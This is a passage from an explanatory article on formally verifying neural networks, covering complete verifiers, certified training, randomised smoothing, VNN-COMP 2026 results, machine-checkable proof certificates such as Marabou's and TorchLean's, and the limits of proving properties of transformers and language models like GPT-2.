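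Marabou, which Katz and others released in 2019, kept the simplex search but added bound propagation and support for other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU signs leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the conflict so that it doesn't explore the same combination again.

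### Why exact answers can take so long

A ReLU is "on" when it passes its input through and "off" when it returns zero. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and linear programming can quickly decide whether the property holds for each one. The two-input network has at most four patterns, while a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, in this case a counterexample, is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. The large number of patterns doesn't by itself prove that the problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid nearly all of them.

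The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if the condition is met and 0 if it isn't. A network can compute one such expression for each condition, with 1 − a in place of a for "not a". The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so the property can require that too. Proving that no input satisfies everything then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and thousands of other hard problems can be rewritten as these puzzles.

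This result concerns the worst case. Over a small set of inputs, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so a verifier never has to split on them. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that fewer ReLUs stay fixed, which makes the property harder to prove even though the network still computes exactly the same function.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. This limit applies to a single method that has to work for all programs, including those that may run forever, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program.

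A fixed ReLU network also always finishes after the same number of steps. Given a box of inputs and a property made of linear inequalities, one could in principle get an answer by checking every on/off pattern, but this can take too long. Manino and colleagues make a similar distinction for code that implements networks. Software verification is undecidable in general, but an algorithm can answer every question in their benchmark.

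### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over a whole box of inputs around each example, instead of only the error on the example itself. It usually calculates this bound with interval bound propagation, so it produces weights for which interval bounds are reasonably tight.

The two-input network shows why this can make a network less accurate. Interval bounds prove only y ≤ 2. If training halved the weights on h₁ and h₂, interval bounds would prove y ≤ 1, but the network would then return only half the distance between x₁ and x₂.

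Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that the best current methods all use interval bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter. Most recent methods relax the training objective. One of them, SABR, searches for a damaging input near the example and then applies interval bounds only to a small box around that input. These bounds no longer cover every allowed input, but this is harmless because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Another method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the interval bound on the error and the error at the worst input found by a search.

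Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods in the same way and compared them across the whole trade-off between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. SABR generally did better when ordinary accuracy mattered more, while MTL-IBP generally did better when provable robustness mattered more. They found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially when larger changes to the image were allowed.

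Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. "Certified accuracy" is the robust accuracy that a verifier could prove, given a limit on how much each colour value may change.

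| Images and limit on each change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the price is high.

The certified figures are minimums, since some of the images the verifier did not settle may be robust too. A wider version of the first network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on another 14.3% of the images, so the wider network could be either more or less robust than the narrower one.

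### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its best-known form in 2019. The method builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g adds random noise to every value in it and returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy result.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and f gives the noisy image its most likely label with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within a distance

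R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a fraction p of the distribution below it. The theorem holds because the noisy versions of two nearby images overlap heavily. Moving the image a short way can therefore change the probability of a label only slightly, and in the worst case a move of length R brings p down to exactly one half.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the camera image with three million values, a single value could change by up to 0.32, but if all of them changed equally, each could change by only about 0.0002, a twentieth of one brightness level.

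Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling. If f gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 0.62. The theorem is exact, but a certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because its estimate of p may be too high.

The method works for networks of any size because it only requires running f many times. The guarantee applies only to g, so anyone who wants it has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of every image and accepting any accuracy lost to the noise.

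### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all the questions about one group of networks normally have to fit into six hours. The verifiers run on cloud machines that cost the same to rent, and most teams in 2026 chose one with a single graphics processor.

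The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Many were about local robustness. Others were about whether an aircraft's collision advice was right, whether a controller would keep a drone stable, or whether a network's plan for a power grid broke the grid's limits by more than a set amount. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, and includes the sign conditions from each split in its linear bounds. It settled 3,164 of the questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

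The overall share depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Nearly a third were about tiny sentence classifiers, and several tools answered almost all of those. The winner's results on six groups of questions show the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Time per question | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
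| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first attempted the ACAS Xu questions, some of the computations took days and others never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 questions within the time limit.

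The number of parameters (weights and added constants) in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner answered every question about VGGNet16 but left 77 of 200 unanswered for transformers less than a thousandth the size of VGGNet16. That comparison somewhat exaggerates how hard the transformers are, because the people who wrote the transformer questions had removed the ones that simple linear bounds could answer.

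Language models are also transformers, but they are far larger than any network in the competition. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the largest models with published weights reached a trillion in 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The competition's small vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers also simplified them to make verification feasible. Manino and colleagues consider any network with more than a few million neurons a challenge.

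Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Five of the thirteen tools had no wrong answers. One of these, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 questions settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

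These counts probably miss some errors. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a claim that a property holds. They learn that such a claim is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. The competition therefore includes networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions, and others with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made its one mistake on a network with a hidden counterexample.

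The vision transformer cases offer no such protection. A tool called Act reported that the property held in all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues point out that these cases may not reveal unsound tools, because their creators had removed most of those with counterexamples. A program that always answered "holds" might also have scored 200. Act may be better at transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers on other networks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it is.

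The number of wrong answers counted against a verification tool can depend on the scoring rules. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, which raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. SobolBox had the most under either rule because it estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer calls its "holds" answers high-confidence but unsound.

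In both years, the organisers said the long-term goal was to require every tool to supply a proof whenever it claims that a property holds.

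## From a verifier's answer to a machine-checked theorem

When a network verifier reports that a property holds, it gives the user no proof that a kernel could check. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou are large programs built for speed, and the wrong answers in the yearly competition show that they have bugs. A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but running the network cannot confirm that a property holds.

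Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it close to infeasible to prove a verifier as complex as Marabou correct. The verifier can instead output a certificate, data that lets an independent program check the verdict. Then only the checker has to be correct, and as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, the checker can be relatively simple. Proof assistants divide the work between tactics and the kernel in the same way.

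### Multipliers that produce a contradiction

ReLU verifiers spend much of their time on linear inequalities. Around 1900, the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas discovered a simple way to show that no values satisfy all the inequalities in a set. When none do, one can always multiply the inequalities by suitable nonnegative numbers and add the results so that every variable cancels and an impossible inequality remains, such as 0 ≤ −1 or 0 < 0. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate.

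The two-input network from the previous section computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(−z) and z = x₁ − x₂. Suppose that y can exceed 1. Together with the linear bounds on the two ReLUs, this gives three inequalities:

h₁ − z/2 ≤ 1/2

h₂ + z/2 ≤ 1/2

−h₁ − h₂ < −1

Multiplying each constraint by 1 and adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0 on the right, so the sum is 0 < 0. This is false, so no inputs can make y exceed 1. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1.

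A checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining statement is false. If the verifier had output 1, 2, 1, the left side would have been h₂ + z/2, and the checker would have rejected the certificate. Finding the right multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Gokavarapu (2025) gives a ten-line checker in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and proves that a contradictory set of inequalities in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The certificate for a single contradiction can therefore be short even when there are many inequalities.

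Lean's mathematical library has a tactic called `linarith` that works this way:

```
example (h₁ h₂ z : ℝ)
    (b₁ : h₁ ≤ (z + 1) / 2) (b₂ : h₂ ≤ (1 - z) / 2) :
    h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 := by linarith
```

The tactic searches for multipliers and uses them to build a proof term for the kernel to check.

This proof assumes the two linear bounds, b₁ and b₂, which must also be proved. Part of their justification is another sum of inequalities. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 to −x₂ ≤ 0 gives z ≤ 1, and z ≥ −1 follows similarly. The rest depends on the shape of the ReLU graph, which is not a straight line, so multipliers alone can't prove it. A checker therefore also needs a few built-in rules about ReLUs, such as the rule that if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input.

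### Joining the branches

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, each case needs its own certificate. The valve network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is an example. For x between −1 and 2, linear bounds alone proved only f(x) ≤ 4/3. Write r and s for the outputs of the two ReLUs, suppose that r − s > 1, and split on the second ReLU:

- If x ≥ 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so r ≤ x and −s ≤ 1 − x. Adding these gives r − s ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption.
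- If x ≤ 1, the second ReLU returns zero, so −s ≤ 0. The line above the first ReLU is now lower, because x only goes up to 1, and it gives r ≤ x/2 + 1/2. Adding both to half of x ≤ 1 gives r − s ≤ 1 again.

The complete certificate is a tree. Its root records which ReLU the verifier split on, and each of its two leaves holds the multipliers for one case. The checker must confirm that every leaf is correct and that the cases cover every possibility. If the branches were x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0.9, both leaves could be correct, but the proof would not cover x = 0.95.

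*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives formal rules for building such trees and proves them sound. One rule closes a branch that has a valid certificate, and another closes a parent once all its branches are closed. A third, called Merge, combines bounds from the branches into one bound for the parent. In the valve example, Merge would turn the two results into f(x) ≤ 1 for the whole range, which the verifier could then use elsewhere without returning to the branches. The paper outlines an experimental protocol for competition benchmarks, but the size of these certificates in practice is still an open question.

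Both of Gokavarapu's papers require certificates made of exact fractions, because a checker that rounds can accept a false contradiction. Suppose the inequalities are p ≤ 3/10 and p ≥ 1/10 + 2/10, which p = 3/10 satisfies. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A checker using this arithmetic would find the lower limit slightly above the upper one and accept a proof that no such p exists. With fractions, the two limits are equal and there is no contradiction. The verifier can still round during its search, as long as the multipliers it outputs work in exact arithmetic. A network's weights cause no difficulty, since every finite floating-point number is exactly equal to a fraction.

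### Marabou's certificates

Marabou can produce certificates of this kind. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it builds the tree during the search, adding a node at each split and a list of multipliers whenever it closes a branch or derives a new bound. This mode supports only some of Marabou's features. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that the multipliers in 77 leaves failed to give a contradiction, probably because of rounding. The checker rejected these faulty proofs even though Marabou's verdicts were correct.

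The main difficulty is the size of the certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reduced the size by removing unnecessary steps. Marabou derives many bounds that it never needs, so their program works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the bounds that led to it. It also drops any of these bounds that the contradiction doesn't need. For example, if a sum ends in 0 ≤ −2 and one bound accounts for only 1 of that 2, the program can drop the bound because the sum without it ends in 0 ≤ −1, which is still a contradiction.

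Their averages for five groups of networks, before and after this pruning, were:

| Networks | ReLUs | Lists of multipliers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s |
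| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |

These averages cover only the questions that every version of the program solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. The number of lists is also a poor guide to how long checking takes. The digit classifier's certificates contained a sixth as many lists as those for ACAS Xu but took 25 times as long to check before pruning. Each list has room for one multiplier per equation describing the network, and a larger network has more equations.

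Producing certificates limits how many questions Marabou can answer. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 questions, with 16 gigabytes available. Deleting unused bounds during the search eliminated these failures and raised the number answered from 123 to 151, but the other 29 hit the five-hour time limit. The best tools in the 2026 competition, which did not have to supply proofs, needed less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu question. Isac and colleagues used a single processor, whereas most competitors had a graphics card, so certificates account for only part of the difference.

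The largest network that Isac and colleagues tested was the digit classifier, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues list the same design as having about 575,000 parameters, while the largest network in their competition had 138 million. Isac and colleagues say they included every competition benchmark on which the certificate-producing version of Marabou worked reasonably well.

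All these checking times come from Marabou's built-in checker, a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. Trusting this checker is better than trusting the whole verifier, but nobody has proved the checker correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement called Imarabou in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a prover, so their theorems describe the same program that runs. Imarabou calculates exactly, and they proved its core correct, meaning that if the multipliers pass the check, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved several facts about how the tree covers the cases, which are steps towards proving the whole checker correct. Imarabou is more reliable in principle, but in their tests it scaled less well than the C++ program. In late 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed support for checking the derived bounds as future work for the verified checker.

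Even a completely verified checker would not guarantee that the certificate is about the trained network. Imarabou receives a table of equations and a list of ReLUs, and a successful check shows that these have no solution that violates the property. Whether the table describes the trained network depends on the code that reads the network file and simplifies the problem. Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording the proof, so a mistake in that step would produce a valid certificate about a different network.

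### TorchLean

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by defining the network inside Lean. Developers normally write a network in a framework such as PyTorch, convert it to an exchange format called ONNX, and give the converted file to a verifier. Each step can slightly change the function the network computes. For example, if the conversion treats the edges of an image differently, the verifier may correctly prove a theorem about a network that differs from the one in use.

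In TorchLean, a network is a Lean object built from tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The dimensions of each array are part of its type, so Lean's type checker rejects a network that feeds 64 numbers into a layer expecting 100. TorchLean then translates the network into a computation graph, a list of operations in which each one uses only earlier results. For the two-input network, the graph would be:

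1. z₁ = x₁ − x₂
2. z₂ = x₂ − x₁
3. h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
4. h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
5. y = h₁ + h₂

TorchLean gives each operation a mathematical definition, and these definitions determine the function the graph computes. It can evaluate the same graph on different kinds of values. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the example returns 0.5. With the range from 0 to 1 for both inputs, it returns the range from 0 to 2. Evaluating the graph on ranges is called interval bound propagation. Proofs use exact real numbers as inputs, and TorchLean also has a model of 32-bit arithmetic for execution.

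Using one graph for everything makes it possible to prove the bounds sound one operation at a time. For addition, if h₁ lies in one range and h₂ in another, their sum lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Once every operation in a graph has a theorem like this, induction along the list proves the bounds sound for the whole graph. George and colleagues have proved interval bounds sound this way. They have also proved that, for supported operations, TorchLean's method of calculating derivatives is correct. Training and some proofs about controllers rely on these derivatives.

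For tighter bounds, TorchLean can import results from α,β-CROWN. The imported certificate contains the range of each ReLU's input, the lines above and below each ReLU, their slopes, and the signs fixed by any splits. TorchLean's checker recalculates each step on its own graph and rejects the certificate if the numbers don't match. The theorem it aims for has the form

checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true implies Φ(⟦G⟧)

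where G is the graph, Φ the property, C the certificate, and ⟦G⟧ the function that the graph computes. In words, if the checker accepts the certificate, the function has the property.

Using such a theorem still requires establishing that the checker returned "true". Lean's kernel can do this by working through the calculation itself, which is slow for a large network. Running the checker as a compiled program is much faster, but users then have to trust the compiler and the processor too.

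The difference affects how to read TorchLean's results. On 30 robustness questions about a handwritten-digit classifier, interval bounds run in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but George and colleagues do not count those as Lean results until Lean's checker has replayed them. They describe the 6 as Lean-verified, but the Lean program that produced them used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about. These 6 answers are therefore weaker than theorems such as the one about even numbers, for which the kernel checked a complete proof term.

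A second test used a much simpler classifier, which multiplies 64 pixel values by weights and adds them up, with no ReLUs. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. TorchLean's checker certified 318 images as robust when each value could change by up to 0.02, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. Checking can therefore be fast when no splitting is needed, but this test gives little evidence about deeper networks.

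Several parts of TorchLean remain outside any proof. Its fast GPU routines are ordinary compiled code. TorchLean specifies the mathematical operation each routine should perform, and treats their agreement as an assumption if developers have only tested it. External solvers are also unproved, but they don't need to be trusted if Lean checks their certificates. Networks imported from ONNX first pass through a Python script, which could introduce conversion errors. The full search that makes α,β-CROWN effective does not yet run inside Lean.

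Staying within the formal model can be very slow. In one stage of training a controller, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with its model of 32-bit arithmetic. Few developers would accept a slowdown of that size, which is why the unproved GPU code matters.

### Earlier work in Isabelle and Rocq

Researchers had reasoned about networks in proof assistants before TorchLean. George and colleagues cite several predecessors, including tools that Achim Brucker and Amy Stell built in 2023 to import trained classifiers into Isabelle, where users can prove safety or correctness properties of them. The resulting theorems, like TorchLean's, are about the network as a mathematical object and not just a table of constraints.

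The Rocq projects dealt with narrower parts of the problem. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved guarantees about a learned model's error on new data. This is a statistical result, unlike a proof that covers every input in a set. Andrei Aleksandrov and Kim Völlinger formalised piecewise linear activation functions, including ReLU, and in 2025 they and Leo Gummersbach published a formally verified converter that imports networks into Rocq. TorchLean relies on an unverified script for its own import step.

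Researchers had also proved the mathematics behind certificates in proof assistants before anyone applied it to networks. Desmartin and colleagues note earlier proofs of Farkas's lemma in Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2. TorchLean puts more of the process in one place, so developers can train a network, run it and check bounds on it from a single definition.

### What the theorem says

Suppose a verifier reports that a digit classifier is robust on a picture of a 7, and a proof assistant's kernel has checked the whole argument. In plain language, the theorem reads:

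"For every list of 64 real numbers that each differ by at most 0.02 from the corresponding number in this list, the function defined by these operations and weights, calculated exactly, gives a higher score to label 7 than to any other label."

A reader can accept the theorem without trusting the verifier that found the bounds or the graphics card it ran on, but must trust the kernel, the axioms, and that Lean defines each operation as intended. Someone must also confirm that the weights in the theorem are those of the deployed network and that the 64 numbers came from a picture of a 7, since the theorem would still be true if they came from a picture of a 1.

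## How far proof reaches into language models

A language model with fixed weights is a mathematical function, like the digit classifier, so one could state a similar theorem about it. But language models are transformers, which contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU.

### Why transformers are harder to bound

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers then pass information between tokens. From each token's numbers, an attention layer computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the query numbers of one by the key numbers of the other and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the scores s₁ to s_K into weights:

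wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output is the average of the values, weighted in this way.

Attention can be defined formally, but its output is hard to bound. George and colleagues included attention in TorchLean, along with theorems that FlashAttention, a faster way to organise the arithmetic, computes the same function.

In a ReLU network, a verifier multiplies varying numbers only by fixed weights, which keeps everything linear between the ReLUs. In attention, the query and the key both vary with the input. Suppose that q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two linear upper bounds on the product qk are

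1 + q − k  and  1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first bound gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two bounds swap values. The smaller bound is always better, but taking the smaller of the two is not a linear operation. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) noticed that the smaller of two bounds a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so the methods for choosing lines below a ReLU also work here. They used an optimiser to choose a mixture of the two bounds for each product. On sentiment classifiers with six layers, they certified changes to one word's embedding up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the first bound.

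Softmax adds a different problem, because raising one score lowers the weight of every other token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that treats these ranges separately has to allow for the first two weights both being 0.5, so it cannot prove that the first token always gets the most attention. But the weights add up to 1, and the first and third tokens take up at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3 and the first always gets the most.

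Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of this problem exactly. When each of K scores can vary within a given range, the worst case for a weighted average occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2^K combinations to check, and they proved that K + 1 of them are enough. For small attention networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, their method raised the share of correctly classified images that they could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

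Text also comes in separate tokens, with nothing in between. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens. Verifiers usually avoid checking each text by letting the embeddings vary continuously within a small distance, as they do with pixels. But unlike a slightly changed pixel, which still gives a possible photograph, a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any text. Zhang and colleagues allow changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which they estimate is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence.

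The sentence classifiers in the yearly competition come closer to real text. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. According to Ladner and colleagues, the classifiers' designers rephrased each sentence in many ways, turned each version into an embedding, and drew the smallest box that contained those embeddings. A proof covers the whole box, including all the rephrased versions. But it applies only to the classifier, which has 128 ReLUs and reads the embeddings, not to the language model that produced them. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box.

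Loose bounds get looser with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. Zhang and colleagues bounded a four-layer transformer one layer at a time. They could certify which token got the most attention in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and 0% in the fourth, although a search for counterexamples found none in 95% of third-layer cases and 80% of fourth-layer cases.

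### Results for GPT-2

To handle more layers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole stack with a linear approximation around the input, plus an error term. This let them extend certification to GPT-2. For each model, the table gives the share of cases they certified and the share in which their own attacks found no counterexample. All the embedding numbers could change at once, each by up to the amount shown.

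| Model | Parameters | What has to stay the same | Change | Certified | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Most likely next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Most likely next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Token with the most attention, in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% |

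These results are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the error terms. They tried random changes to the input and multiplied the largest error they saw by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, they certified two GPT-2 cases that an attack then refuted, so they raised the factor to 2 and found no more such cases. They also have a formula that bounds the error rigorously, but on their four-layer test model it gave values at least 75 times as large as the estimates.

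In one comparison, they certified a property of GPT-2's first layer, how much attention goes to one particular token, in 85.4% of cases at a change of 0.005. The property survived their attacks in only 44.8% of cases. A sound method cannot certify a case that has a counterexample, so many of those certificates are wrong unless the two figures measure different things.

GPT-3 is about 1,400 times the size of GPT-2. Ladner and colleagues cite early work by NeuralSAT's developers on a method for large GPT models. But even a rigorous proof of this kind for a current model would show only that its next token doesn't change, not that the token is good.

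*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves something more useful about larger models by considering one prompt at a time. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree with a known probability on each branch. BEAVER explores the most likely branches and adds up the probabilities of the replies that obey a rule and of those that break it. Suppose these totals are 0.6 and 0.3 so far. The model then obeys the rule with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the unexplored branches contain. In tests on five language models and three safety tasks, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a method based on random sampling. It needs a program to decide whether a reply obeys the rule, and its bound for one prompt no longer applies if one word of the prompt changes.

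### Compact proofs

Most verifiers use only a network's architecture and weights, without any account of how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network this way makes proofs about it shorter.

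"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained on a task called Max-of-K. The input is a list of K numbers, here four numbers from 0 to 63, and the right output is the largest. Each transformer has a single attention layer and nothing else between the embeddings and the output. Unlike local robustness, the bounds concern whether the model gives the right answer, and they cover all possible lists. This is possible because the task has an exact definition.

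There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the cases by 64.

The shorter proofs depend on how the networks work. Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever a number goes up by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. If a list contains 31, 30 and two much smaller numbers, 31 gets about 77% of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The layer then copies whatever it attends to, so 31 gets the highest output score, and the order of the list has little effect.

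This structure allows a proof that checks far fewer cases. Because attention takes averages, the output for a mixed list such as 5, 9, 40, 12 is closely related to the outputs for simpler lists such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all the corresponding lists with at most three different numbers, it is right on the mixed list too, so they had to check only the simpler lists.

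Bounding parts of the network separately shortens the proof further, but loses information about how the parts vary together. Rearranging the terms first recovers some of it. Suppose that y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1, and we want the lowest value of (−y) + (y + z). Bounding each bracket separately gives −10.1. Moving y from the second bracket into the first cancels it and gives −0.1, the true minimum.

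| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with the rearrangement | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and consistently found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be better for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. A proof can therefore also test an explanation of the network, since a wrong explanation gives a poor bound.

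The main obstacle was noise, meaning small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. Removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position in the list barely changed the networks' accuracy, but a proof must still allow for the most damage that part could do. The gap between the typical case and the worst case widens when errors combine. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

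They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small from layer to layer. If so, understanding a large model's algorithm would not be enough to give a short proof about the model. Their networks also lack the ReLU layers and normalisation steps of real language models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks. Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to GPT-2 but proved much less. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads, units that run side by side within a layer, as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues proved that one head would keep its attention on the same token in all 60 test prompts under embedding changes of up to 0.0005. They could prove this for the other head in only one prompt. The result concerns the first layer, so it doesn't depend on the sampled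 error term. It shows that one explanation is more stable than the other, but does not bound how often GPT-2 is right.

### Estimates that can be revised

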